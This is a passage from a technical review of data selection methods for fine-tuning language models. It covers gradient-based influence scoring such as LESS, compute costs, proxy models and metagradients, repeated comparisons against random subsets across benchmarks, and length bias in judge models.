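$D$ is the pool, $\Delta$ is the largest distance between any two of its examples, and $d \ge 3$ is the dimension of the representation. $C_\star$ and $C_d$ are constants. The first two terms reflect that a random subset resembles the whole pool more closely as it grows. The other two are the distances to the target set from the pool and from the best subset. Nayak and colleagues use the theorem to explain why targeted selection loses its advantage at larger budgets.

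The proof relies on small changes in the training data causing small changes in the trained model. To ensure this, it assumes that the training loss is strongly convex in the parameters, meaning it has a single minimum and curves upwards in every direction from it. A neural network's loss is not strongly convex, because swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, gives different parameters with exactly the same loss.

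The predicted rate also explains little. With $d = 8{,}192$, raising the budget from 500 to 10,000 lowers $B^{-1/d}$ by less than 0.04%, and halving it would take a budget about $10^{2466}$ times larger. Nayak and colleagues note that the data may effectively vary in far fewer dimensions. With ten dimensions, the same increase would lower the term by 26%. They plotted the measured advantage on MMLU-Pro against the predicted rate for 8,192 dimensions and found that, for three of the rules, the advantage declined about as fast as predicted or more slowly up to 2,500 examples. But the predicted line is almost flat over that range, so an advantage that did not shrink at all would fit about as well.

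The last two terms add to the problem. $W_1(D, Q)$ does not depend on the budget, and $W_1(S^*, Q)$ will usually grow with it, because a larger subset has to include candidates further from the target set. The limit as a whole therefore need not fall as the budget grows. If the budget equals the size of the pool, $S^*$ is the pool itself and the two terms are equal, so the theorem still allows a substantial advantage even though every candidate is included. The advantage does shrink in the experiments, but the theorem does not establish that it will. It may shrink because the pool runs out of good matches.

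### Newer base models and a different pool

Nayak and colleagues repeated the experiments with Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B Base and Olmo 3 7B. With all four, gradient distance still predicted the loss on the target set. It predicted performance on BBH and HumanEval less well with SmolLM3 and Qwen3, which were pretrained on very large amounts of text. With round-robin, LESS remained the best of the three representations on most tasks, though in some cases the untuned model beat every tuned one. The pattern among the rules also held in part, as round-robin did best on BBH with Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, and UOT often did best on MMLU-Pro with Olmo 3 at large budgets.

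They also combined the five target sets to select data for all five tasks at once, and the results were close to those for single tasks. However, round-robin gives each target example equal turns, so tasks with more examples get more of the choices. BBH supplies 81 of the 184 target examples and gets 44% of the choices, while GSM8K supplies 8 and gets 4%. Dai and colleagues avoided this imbalance by using 50 target examples for each task.

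Changing the pool affected the results more than changing the model. Nayak and colleagues drew 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a recent collection with more mathematics, programming and precise instruction following than Tulu V2. Gradient distance still predicted the loss, but RDS+ and the text embeddings now often matched or beat LESS on BBH, HumanEval and GSM8K. LESS kept its lead on TydiQA. No selection rule was consistently best across tasks, budgets and models, and random selection was again competitive at large budgets. Nayak and colleagues attribute this to careful curation, since a random draw from a good pool already contains useful examples. The preference for round-robin at small budgets and UOT at large ones may therefore not apply to pools other than Tulu V2.

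Computing gradients for the whole pool is the most compute-intensive step of LESS, so Nayak and colleagues also tested small proxy models such as the 135-million-parameter SmolLM. At larger budgets, gradients from small proxies outperformed Llama 2 7B's own gradients on three tasks. More pretraining did not reliably make a better proxy. SmolLM2, pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, was better than the original SmolLM, pretrained on 600 billion, on tasks such as BBH and GSM8K at small budgets, but the original did at least as well on the others.

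## Cost, and cheaper or more exact estimates of influence

Selection saves compute only if scoring the pool takes less compute than the training it avoids. LESS may not meet this condition, because it computes gradients for every example in the pool.

### Counting the operations

A model with $N$ parameters uses each one in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass takes roughly $2N$ operations per token. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about twice as many, bringing a training step to about $6N$ per token. Computing an example's loss therefore takes about a third as much computation as training on it, and computing its gradient takes about the same amount as training.

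If one epoch of training on the whole pool costs 1, scoring the pool by loss costs 0.33. IFD needs a second forward pass over each response alone. In the pool Xia and colleagues used, responses make up about 30% of the 95.7 million tokens, so IFD would cost 0.43. Scoring by gradients at a single checkpoint costs 1. LESS computes gradients at four checkpoints after a four-epoch warmup on 5% of the pool, a total of 4.2. With the final training included, the costs are:

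| Training data | One epoch of final training | Four epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 5% selected by loss | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 5% selected by IFD | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| 5% selected by gradients at one checkpoint | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| 5% selected by LESS | 4.25 | 4.40 |
| Full pool | 1.00 | 4.00 |

On this count, LESS takes more compute than training on the full dataset, even for four epochs. LoRA changes the proportions somewhat because it needs no gradients for the frozen weights. The compute for a training step is then closer to $4N$, and a forward pass takes about half of that.

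The running times that Xia and colleagues report are more favourable to LESS. On a single A100 GPU, the warmup took 6 hours, computing the gradients took 48, and choosing the subset took less than a minute. The warmup equals a fifth of an epoch of training on the full pool, so at that speed four epochs on the full pool would take 120 hours. Running LESS and then training for four epochs on its subset would take 60. By operation count, the gradients should have taken 20 times as long as the warmup, and it is unclear why they took only 8 times as long.

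Reusing the projected gradients also reduces the preparation time per task. Once they have been computed, a new target task needs only the gradients of its few target examples and a quick search. The 54 hours of preparation average 18 hours per task over three tasks, and 2.7 hours over twenty. The stored gradients can also be used for several trained models.

### Selection under a fixed compute budget

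Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, put the cost of scoring into the selection problem itself. Instead of limiting the number of examples, they limit the total compute $K$:

$$\max_{S \subseteq D} P(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_{\text{train}}(S) + \sum_{z \in D} C_{\text{score}}(z) \le K$$

where $P(S)$ is the performance of the model trained on $S$. The sum runs over the whole pool because every candidate needs a score, including those the method rejects.

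They trained more than 600 models for one epoch each, on 2.5% to 100% of the pool from the LESS experiments. The base models were Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and Llama 3 8B, and the targets were MMLU, BBH and IFEval. They compared random selection with BM25, a small text encoder, perplexity and LESS. For perplexity and LESS, a 7-billion-parameter model always did the scoring. The table gives their estimates of the compute used for scoring, and each estimate as a share of one full training epoch.

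| Method | Operations | Share of an epoch, 7B model | Share of an epoch, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 10⁸ | about 0 | about 0 |
| Text encoder | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1% | 0.1% |
| Perplexity | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 34% | 3% |
| LESS | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ | 184% | 17% |

The estimate for LESS relies on the running times above, which is why it comes to 1.8 epochs instead of 4.2.

For a given amount of training data, LESS consistently did best, and perplexity came closest to it. When the compute used for scoring was counted, BM25 and the text encoder did best for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. Perplexity and LESS overtook them only at 70 billion parameters, and only when the subset was larger than 5% of the pool. Model size matters so much because, as the table shows, the compute LESS uses for scoring could train a 7-billion-parameter model for almost two epochs on the full pool, but a 70-billion-parameter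 model on only an additional 17% of it. For the larger model, a 5% subset chosen by LESS should therefore be compared with a random 22% of the pool.

To estimate where the costly methods start to pay off, Yin and Rush fitted each method's results with a curve of diminishing returns:

$$P(k) = P_0 + (\bar P - P_0)\left(1 - e^{-\lambda\, C(k)/C(|D|)}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the amount of data in the subset, $C(k)$ is the total compute used for scoring and training, $P_0$ is the untuned model's score, $\bar P$ is the ceiling on that score, and $\lambda$ describes how quickly a method turns compute into performance. Extrapolating from the two smaller Llama 2 models, they conclude that selecting by perplexity becomes worthwhile when the trained model is about 5 times the size of the scoring model, and selecting by gradients when it is about 10 times the size. The experiments at 70 billion parameters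 are consistent with the figure for gradients. They tested no model near 35 billion parameters, where the figure for perplexity would apply.

These ratios are rough. Because $C(k)$ includes scoring, the formula predicts that performance rises after scoring alone, before any training. It also assumes that no method can beat one epoch on the full pool, but LESS sometimes does. Someone who wants the best possible model might therefore reasonably use more compute to select data than to train on all of it.

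LESS also becomes more competitive when its compute is spread over several specialised models. For Llama 2 7B on MMLU, it matched the most efficient alternatives when its compute was spread over 10 tasks and beat them at 20. With the 13-billion-parameter model, it matched them at 5 tasks and beat them at 10 on MMLU, and did so at 2 and 5 tasks on IFEval. Training for more epochs should help too, since it increases the compute used for training but not for scoring.

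*Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) uses the compute budget to determine both how much data to use and which examples to select. A model trained for only a fixed number of steps may not converge, so the best subset for a short run may differ from the best one for a long run.

### Train on Validation

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, avoid computing a gradient for each candidate. They use the fact that an inner product is symmetric. If a small step on a candidate lowers the loss on a target example, an equal step on the target example should lower the loss on the candidate by about the same amount. Let $\theta_z$ be the parameters after a step on candidate $z$, and $\theta_Q$ the parameters after a step on the whole target set $Q$. Then

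$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{z' \in Q}\big[\ell(\theta; z') - \ell(\theta_z; z')\big] \;\approx\; \ell(\theta; z) - \ell(\theta_Q; z)$$

The left side is the average benefit of training on $z$. Measuring it directly would take a separate training step for every candidate. Computing the right side takes only one step on the target set, plus each candidate's loss before and after that step. If the step lowers one candidate's loss from 1.40 to 1.32 and another's from 1.40 to 1.39, the first is the better choice.

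The full method has several rounds, four in the main experiments. In each round, the model trains for an epoch on a small random part of the pool, and a copy of it then trains for an epoch on the target set at a tenth of the learning rate. A candidate's score is the change in its loss between the model and the copy, averaged over the rounds. Short responses have more variable scores, so Jain and colleagues divide the pool into ten bands by length and select equally from each. In their main results, half of the subset consists of high-scoring examples and the other half is random.

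The experiments used Llama 3 8B and pools of 36,864 examples from three instruction datasets. The method selected 8,192 examples from a pool, using 1,024 target examples. Over ten runs in each of five set-ups, models trained on the selected data had a lower test loss than those trained on random data, and a lower loss than those trained on data selected by LESS in four of the five. LESS did slightly better in the fifth, where the target was Slim Orca, a set of answers with reasoning, and the pool contained only Alpaca data.

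However, Jain and colleagues measured only loss, which is an unreliable guide to task performance. Their target set is also more than ten times the size of the one for BBH. It is unclear how well the method would work with eight examples.

The method saves less compute than it first appears to. Four rounds require eight forward passes over the pool, or $16N$ operations per token, compared with $24N$ for LESS, which computes gradients at four checkpoints. The method also avoids storing and projecting gradients, but the losses measured after the step on the target set can't be reused for another target, so each new target needs four more forward passes. Leaving aside the short training runs, the two methods use the same compute for two targets, and LESS uses less for three or more.

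### A proxy made from the model itself

Scoring with a smaller model also takes less compute, but Nayak and colleagues found with SmolLM and Pythia that off-the-shelf models are unpredictable proxies. In *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead make the proxy by compressing the model they intend to train. Their method, IProX, replaces each large weight matrix $W$ with an approximation $\widehat W$, the product of two thin matrices.

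The standard way to choose such an approximation minimises the total squared error in the entries of $W$. That can preserve the model's loss while badly distorting its influence scores, as Chen, Qi and colleagues found with a small test network. IProX minimises a weighted error instead:

$$\left\| C_\delta^{1/2}\,(W - \widehat W)\, C_h^{1/2} \right\|_F^2$$

The matrix $C_h$ describes the directions in which the layer's inputs are usually large, and $C_\delta$ describes the output directions to which the loss is most sensitive. Errors in those directions get more weight because they would change the gradients most. A second stage briefly trains the compressed model to match the original's gradients and output probabilities. The two stages together use 1% of the pool.

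The experiments used a simplified LESS score, with plain gradients and no random projection, to select 5% of Dolly (about 750 examples). The table shows average scores on MMLU, BBH and TydiQA, with the size of each proxy in brackets.

| Trained model | Own gradients | Off-the-shelf proxy | Smallest IProX | Largest IProX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.1 | 47.4 (1B) | 47.5 (1.3B) | 49.0 (2.5B) |
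| Gemma 3 4B | 45.2 | 44.1 (1B) | 45.7 (1.6B) | 47.1 (3B) |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.7 | 63.8 (1.7B) | 64.2 (1.5B) | 65.3 (3.1B) |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.2 | 59.1 (1.5B) | 60.4 (3.3B) | 61.6 (5.8B) |

IProX beat the off-the-shelf proxy in every case, though it used a smaller model only for Qwen3. With Llama 3.2 3B, computing influence took about 90 minutes with the full model, 43 to 51 minutes with IProX (including the time to build the proxy), and about 40 minutes with the off-the-shelf model. IProX therefore takes roughly half as long as the full model, but its advantage over the off-the-shelf model is that it selects better subsets.

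The size of that advantage is uncertain. On MMLU, the choice of proxy changed each model's score by less than one point, and the largest differences were on TydiQA. The main comparison also has no random baseline, so it does not show how much better any of these subsets were than randomly selected ones.

### Differentiating through training

The scores described so far estimate the immediate effect of taking a step on an example, without accounting for how later training changes that effect. Suppose a step lowers the target loss by 0.10 and each later step undoes half of the remaining reduction. After three more steps, the reduction is only 0.0125, but the one-step estimate is still 0.10.

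*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* presents a way to calculate the effect that survives to the end. It gives each training example a weight $w_i$ and treats the final target loss $L$ as a function of those weights. The derivative of $L$ with respect to the weights is the metagradient:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{t+1}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_t(s_t, w)}{\partial w_i}$$

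Here $s_t$ is the state of the model and optimiser after $t$ steps, and $h_t$ is the update that produces the next state. The second factor describes how the example's weight changes one step, and the first describes how that change affects the final loss after all the later steps. TracIn and LESS in effect replace the first factor with the gradient of the target loss at step $t$.

Calculating the first factor requires every training state in reverse order, and storing them all would take too much memory. The REPLAY algorithm saves a few states and repeats parts of the training to recover the others. For $T$ training steps and a chosen constant $k$, it stores on the order of $k \log_k T$ states and runs the training $1 + \log_k T$ times. With 1,000 steps and $k = 10$, that means about 30 stored states and four training runs. In ordinary training procedures, a tiny change in the data can have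 erratic effects, so the metagradients are often infinite or unhelpful. The procedure may need adjusting to respond more smoothly.

The selection method starts from a random choice of data and improves it over several rounds. In each round, it samples part of the pool at random, adds a copy of each sampled example whose extra weight would lower the target loss, and removes a copy of each one whose extra weight would raise it. Every round needs another training run and its replay, so compute grows with the number of rounds.

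With Gemma 2B, the method scored 36.7 on BBH, compared with 35.2 for both LESS and the full pool. On MMLU it scored 42.5, compared with 41.8 for LESS (a gain of 0.8 points before rounding) and 41.2 for the full pool. These gains are modest for so much extra work, and the comparison does not include a random subset. The method also showed signs of overfitting, which is unsurprising because it adjusts about 270,000 counts to reduce the loss on a handful of target examples.

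### Do better estimates select better subsets?

Researchers can also use metagradients to check how accurate other influence estimates are. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) trained Gemma 2B on instruction data, then repeatedly removed a random 1% of the examples and retrained the model with all other sources of randomness fixed. Losses predicted from metagradients had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses. Two earlier estimators, neither of which was LESS, did no better than guessing.

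That accuracy is impressive, but it may not carry over to selecting small subsets. The metagradient describes small changes around the full dataset, so a prediction that holds when 1% of the data is removed may fail when a selection method keeps only 5%. This could be one reason why metagradient descent updates its choice over many rounds instead of ranking the pool once.

Exact estimates also take more computation when a selection rule such as round-robin needs a separate score for every target example. MAGIC would need 81 replays for BBH. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out that one replay can measure any weighted sum of the target losses, so a method that needs only the average could use a single replay. They estimate the separate scores from a small number of well-chosen sums. So far they have tested this on an image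 classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic about influence in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They tuned chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on small datasets and tested whether three influence methods could find the training examples of the same kind as a test example. For Llama 2 and ten kinds of sentence transformation, the influence methods were 14% to 39% accurate, while simple similarity between hidden states was 100% accurate. On arithmetic problems, all four methods scored at least 98%.

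Examples of the same kind need not be the most useful for training, so the study also retrained the models on the data each method selected. On the sentence transformations and an emotion-recognition test, subsets chosen by hidden states produced better models than those chosen by influence. On arithmetic, all the subsets did about as well as the full dataset.

Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest three causes: errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether training has converged, and a weak link between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour. As evidence for the third, they show that tuning on harmful examples moved Llama 2's parameters no further than tuning on harmless ones (0.13 in both cases), although only the harmful examples made the model comply with harmful requests. But influence depends on the direction of a change as well as its size, and the two tuned models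 were 0.18 apart, almost exactly the distance expected if their parameters had moved at right angles to each other. The MAGIC result also suggests that poor approximation is a larger problem than the definition of influence, at least for predicting loss.

These failures do not necessarily apply to LESS. The formula Li, Zhao and colleagues give for the version without a Hessian is a plain inner product, without the cosine similarity, Adam correction and warmup that LESS adds. LESS scores predicted loss well in Nayak and colleagues' experiments, but those experiments compared groups of 500 examples, and group averages can be reliable even when individual scores contain large errors.

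Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found similarly mixed results in a more controlled test. They pretrained small models with and without sentences that had a particular property, such as a reflexive pronoun or a certain fact. If only the model trained with those sentences learned the property, the sentences should have received high influence scores. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but did not always have the property. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) likewise cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

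More accurate influence estimates have sometimes improved selection, but not reliably. When Chen, Qi and colleagues replaced TracIn with an influence function that approximates the Hessian, Gemma 3 4B's average rose from 45.2 to 47.2, but Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 49.1 to 48.9. In three of four cases, selecting with their largest compressed proxies also produced better data than selecting with the full model's gradients, which the proxies only approximate. The size of the target set may explain part of this, since a more accurate estimate for a few target examples can also fit peculiarities that may not recur in the test.

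## Comparison with random selection across datasets, budgets and benchmarks

To check whether general-purpose methods work outside the experiments that introduced them, several groups have run them in other settings and compared the selected subsets with random ones of the same size. The random subsets often did as well or better.

### AlpaGasus, DEITA and the longest responses

Three other methods often appear alongside IFD in these comparisons. In *AlpaGasus* (2023), ChatGPT rates every example in Alpaca, and the highest-rated ones form the subset. DEITA, from *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023), scores each example's complexity and quality using two models trained on ChatGPT's ratings. It then selects the highest-scoring examples, skipping any that are too similar to those already chosen. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) just selects the examples with the longest responses.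 A model trained on the 1,000 longest in Alpaca outperformed models trained on the whole dataset or the AlpaGasus selection.

### Four datasets and three budgets

Diddee and Ippolito used LLaMA 7B to test these three methods and IFD. They selected subsets of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples from Alpaca, Dolly, Evol (196,000 instructions that ChatGPT made by rewriting simpler ones) and an 88,000-example version of FLAN with at most 50 examples per task. In total, they tested more than 60 configurations.

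On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with those of models trained on random subsets of the same size. Only DEITA consistently beat random selection, and it lost nearly 15% of its lead when the budget rose from 5,000 to 10,000 examples. On Dolly, IFD was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000, so a trial at the smaller budget would have misled anyone choosing a method for the larger one.

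That reversal may be partly due to chance. Dolly has only 15,000 examples, so any two subsets of 10,000 share at least half their members, and models trained on them should not differ much. Diddee and Ippolito also used only 300 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, and in a sample that small, chance alone can move a 50% win rate by about six points either way. Still, a difference too small to measure reliably is a poor reason to spend compute on selection.

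The strict random baseline, which excludes every example that any method chose, did worse than all the other subsets in most tests. The scores are therefore informative, since the examples that every method rejects are worse on average. An ordinary random subset can still compete because it includes some of the examples the methods favour, along with a wider mix of others. On Dolly, a strict baseline of 10,000 examples is impossible because removing even one method's top 10,000 leaves too few.

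### Results that depend on the benchmark

AlpacaEval and IFEval are both meant to measure instruction following, but they gave different rankings. With 1,000 training examples, a model's win rate on AlpacaEval was almost unrelated to its accuracy on IFEval, and at a larger budget the relationship looked slightly negative. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to assess answers as a whole, whereas IFEval checks specific requirements, which an answer can fail even if the judge prefers it.

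Diddee and Ippolito found a third pattern on 100 LLMBar items, where training on the full dataset consistently beat training on any subset, selected or random. Each item contains an instruction and two responses, and the model has to pick the response that follows the instruction.

The results also depended on which multiple-choice tasks were used. Random selection came last on MMLU for all four datasets, but was competitive on the average of a wider set of tasks. The MMLU differences were small. With 1,000 examples, the models trained on AlpaGasus, IFD and longest-response subsets all scored between 34.3% and 35.4% across the four datasets, while guessing would score 25%. A paper could therefore present selection as a clear success by reporting only MMLU, or as a failure by reporting only LLMBar.

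### Selecting can cost more than training

Diddee and Ippolito also estimated each method's cost in dollars. They used the price of ChatGPT for AlpaGasus and the rent of an eight-GPU machine, about $8 an hour, for the others. Random selection and taking the longest responses cost almost nothing.

| Dataset | AlpaGasus | DEITA | IFD | Training on the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13 | 34 | 111 | 16 |
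| Dolly | 4 | 10 | 32 | 5 |
| FLAN | 21 | 57 | 188 | 29 |
| Evol | 50 | 130 | 427 | 216 |

Selecting from Alpaca by IFD costs seven times as much as training on all of it, whatever the budget.

The IFD figure probably reflects the software more than the method. Scoring by IFD should take less than a quarter as many operations as the full training, which ran for three epochs here. For DEITA, faster inference software cut the scoring time for 1,000 examples from 120 minutes to 2, and the table uses the faster figure. A similar speedup for IFD, or scoring with GPT-2 as in Superfiltering, would change the comparison completely.

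Diddee and Ippolito repeated their experiments with LoRA, which takes less compute than full training. The IFEval scores showed no reasonable correlation with those from full training, so a LoRA trial would not have identified the best selection method for a full run.

### Random draws from two larger pools

In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) used newer base models and much larger pools. One pool was OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million mostly machine-written examples from 16 sources. The other was about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on 10,000 examples selected from each pool, and compared six selection methods with five random draws.

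Besides LESS, IFD and highest cross-entropy, they tested three methods new to this comparison. SelectIT has the model rate each example under several prompts and favours examples whose ratings are confident and stable. DiverseEvol repeatedly adds the examples furthest from those already in the subset. ZIP looks for a subset that compresses badly, which means it contains little repetition. The table gives scores averaged over BBH, GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU and IFEval, with IFEval counted twice, under a strict and a loose standard.

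| Training data | Llama 3, OpenHermes | Llama 3, WildChat | Qwen2, OpenHermes | Qwen2, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, mean of five | 53.0 | 53.4 | 58.1 | 59.2 |
| Random, lowest to highest | 51.6–54.0 | 52.8–54.4 | 57.0–59.3 | 58.5–59.6 |
| LESS | 50.8 | 53.5 | 55.5 | 53.8 |
| IFD | 48.7 | 53.1 | 55.1 | 57.4 |
| SelectIT | 51.8 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 58.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 47.6 | 54.1 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
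| DiverseEvol | 53.5 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 59.7 |
| ZIP | 52.9 | 54.6 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| Longest, within clusters | 56.2 | 55.5 | 58.2 | 58.6 |
| Full pool | 57.2 | 54.6 | 59.7 | 61.7 |

The six methods beat all five random draws in 5 of their 24 comparisons with random selection and fell below all five in 10. A method exactly as good as a random draw would beat all five one time in six, or in about 4 of the 24 comparisons.

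Xia, Yu and colleagues also tested for significance and found no method significantly better than random. This result adds little, because the test compared scores across tasks that range from about 30 to over 80, so a steady gain of one or two points would be hard to detect. A low average can also come from a single large failure. With Qwen2 on OpenHermes, the model trained on high cross-entropy examples scored 55 on GSM8K, compared with about 83 for random data, and this gap accounts for the model's entire deficit in average score.

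With Qwen2, DiverseEvol beat all five random draws on both pools, at 10,000 examples and again at 50,000. The margins were mostly tiny (0.2 to 1.7 points), but such consistent gains are unlikely to be luck. The advantage didn't transfer to Llama 3 on WildChat, where DiverseEvol scored below every random draw at both budgets. It also took five to seven days on eight A100 GPUs. The other results at 50,000 need some caution because the Llama 3 scores for LESS, IFD and SelectIT on WildChat are identical to those at 10,000, presumably by mistake.

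Xia, Yu and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quality in a large mixed pool. To test this, they grouped OpenHermes into clusters and selected the highest-scoring examples from each. This raised the average for cross-entropy from 47.6 to 52.5 with Llama 3, and from 54.0 to 57.2 with Qwen2. IFD improved with Llama 3 but got slightly worse with Qwen2. Even with clustering, none of the four quality-based methods reached the average of the random draws, so clustering seems only to have offset part of the loss caused by selecting on scores.

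### Training settings and the missing target

Defenders of selection can object that these tests used poor training settings. Diddee and Ippolito tried three sets of settings for full training, but all used three epochs and batches of 128 examples. With these settings, a model trained on 1,000 examples gets only about 23 updates, compared with about 1,200 for a model trained on all of Alpaca.

Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, show that training settings can change which dataset gives better results. They compared LIMA's 1,000 examples with the 1,000 Alpaca examples that have the longest responses, training Llama 2 7B under 16 combinations of learning rate, schedule, batch size and number of epochs. The Alpaca examples gave better results on all three test sets under some combinations, and LIMA did under others. The best results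 for both datasets came from training for 15 epochs, five times the usual number.

Undertraining affects a random subset as much as a selected one, so it does not explain why random selection does well. It could still hide or reverse a real difference between them. Moon and colleagues recommend comparing datasets at the best settings found for each. Diddee and Ippolito reply that tuning the settings for every method would quickly take more compute than training on the full dataset. That is true, but it is a practical objection and does not show which data are better.

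The lack of a target set is a more basic problem. LESS needs one, so Xia, Yu and colleagues gave it 1,000 random examples from the pool. With that target, LESS selects examples typical of the pool, although it was designed to select examples for a specific task. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence about targeted selection. Diddee and Ippolito think selection is more useful when the goal is known in advance. Following instructions involves so many abilities that a method can improve some and weaken others, so its apparent success depends on the benchmark.

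### Newer base models

A selection method might work better with a model stronger than LLaMA 7B, but the evidence from later models is mixed, even across studies of the same method.

Li, Wang and colleagues obtained some of the best results for IFD. They selected 10,000 examples from each of Alpaca-GPT4, WizardLM and CoT, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and averaged five runs on tests of reasoning, knowledge and programming. IFD beat random selection in five of the six combinations of dataset and model, by 0.5 to 5.7 points. Superfiltering beat random selection in all six, while SelectIT lost to it every time.

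These pools are smaller and more uniform than OpenHermes, which may explain part of the difference from the results of Xia, Yu and colleagues. The base models had also already been instruction-tuned. With Qwen2.5, training on even random subsets beat training on the full pool for all three datasets, which suggests that further tuning harmed the model. Some of IFD's lead may therefore come from selecting examples that changed the model less.

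*H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 50,000-example subsets of Tulu 3, a varied pool of 939,000 examples, on six models. It reports separate averages for six benchmarks with checkable answers and for three in which a judge model rates open-ended answers.

| Model | Checkable: random | IFD | DEITA | Judged: random | IFD | DEITA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 61.5 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 25.1 | 27.1 | 26.8 |
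| Qwen3 4B | 76.4 | 76.8 | 77.0 | 34.7 | 36.5 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.8 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3 8B Instruct | 80.4 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 36.7 | 40.6 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.6 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 36.1 | 39.2 | 36.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.1 | 56.9 | 60.0 | 37.1 | 40.0 | 36.8 |

IFD beat random selection on the judged tests with every model, by 2.5 points on average. On the checkable tests, it scored slightly worse than random selection on average. Its one large gain on those tests was with Qwen3 8B, and that gain depends on a random baseline that looks like a bad training run, because it scored lower on GSM8K and MMLU than the 4-billion-parameter model trained on random data. With Llama 3.1 8B, the random subset had the highest average on the checkable tests of all the 50,000-example subsets, including the one chosen by Cui and colleagues' own method.

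DEITA, the only consistent winner on AlpacaEval in 2024, did about as well as random selection here, and it came behind IFD in all four of Han and Huang's pairwise comparisons. It may have done well earlier because its scorers, which were trained on ChatGPT's ratings, favoured the kinds of answers that GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, also favoured. None of these studies tested this directly.

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, offer an explanation for why random selection does well. They trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on subsets of three question-answering datasets, chosen by five measures of difficulty, including perplexity. Random subsets were consistently competitive and often the best. They then grouped each dataset into clusters and measured how much each subset's distribution over the clusters differed from the full dataset's. Random subsets always differed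 least, and larger differences went with lower accuracy (rank correlations of −0.71 to −0.90). Subset size must account for part of that correlation, because the subsets ranged from 1% to 75% of the data, and larger subsets both match the full data better and train better models.

If random selection works because it covers the data well, selecting deliberately for coverage should work at least as well. Pandia and colleagues tested this by grouping the data into many clusters and taking one random example from each. On the three question-answering datasets, this did about as well as random selection. On 50,000 examples from Tulu 3, which covers many more subjects, it beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons across MMLU, BBH and HumanEval. With 5% of the data, it scored 62.6 on MMLU, against 61.2 for random selection, but 31.8 on HumanEval, against 36.5. Choosing the hardest example in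 each cluster instead of a random one did not improve the results.

*LASER* (2025) reports broader success for a method that scores each of seven instruction categories differently. The method beat the baselines in almost all settings, but showed no significant gain on a pool dominated by two of the categories. In *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), small selected subsets of Alpaca trained better Qwen2.5 models than the full dataset did, as judged by GPT-4, but random subsets often beat the full dataset too. Targeted methods have a somewhat better record in large pools. Ivison and colleagues found one that consistently beat balanced random selection, though random selection beat all but two of the methods they tested.

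### When a longer answer looks like a better one

In the *H-MSAE* results, IFD brought gains on judged tests but none on checkable ones. This is what one would expect if it mainly taught models to write the longer answers that judges tend to prefer. Models tend to copy the length of their training responses, so a selection method can lengthen their answers without making them more accurate.

AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), comes from a logistic regression on the judge's choices, which in simplified form is

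$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(a + b\,\Delta + c)$$

where $a$ depends on the model, $c$ on the instruction and $\Delta$ on the difference in length between the two answers, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The corrected win rate sets $\Delta$ to zero. Suppose a model's answers have $a + c = -0.2$ and their extra length adds 0.6. The judge will prefer them about 60% of the time, but at equal length they would win only 45%. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, from 0.93 to 0.98.

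A preference for longer answers can be justified, because a longer answer may be more complete. In spoken dialogues, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a bias towards longer responses of 17.3% in model judges and 12.9% in human judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated length from content by padding some answers with filler and cutting others to about 40% of their length. Claude slightly preferred the unpadded versions and chose the complete answer over the shortened one 96% of the time. Some recent judges may therefore be less influenced by padding than those used in the original selection papers, but those papers' results still depend on the older judges.

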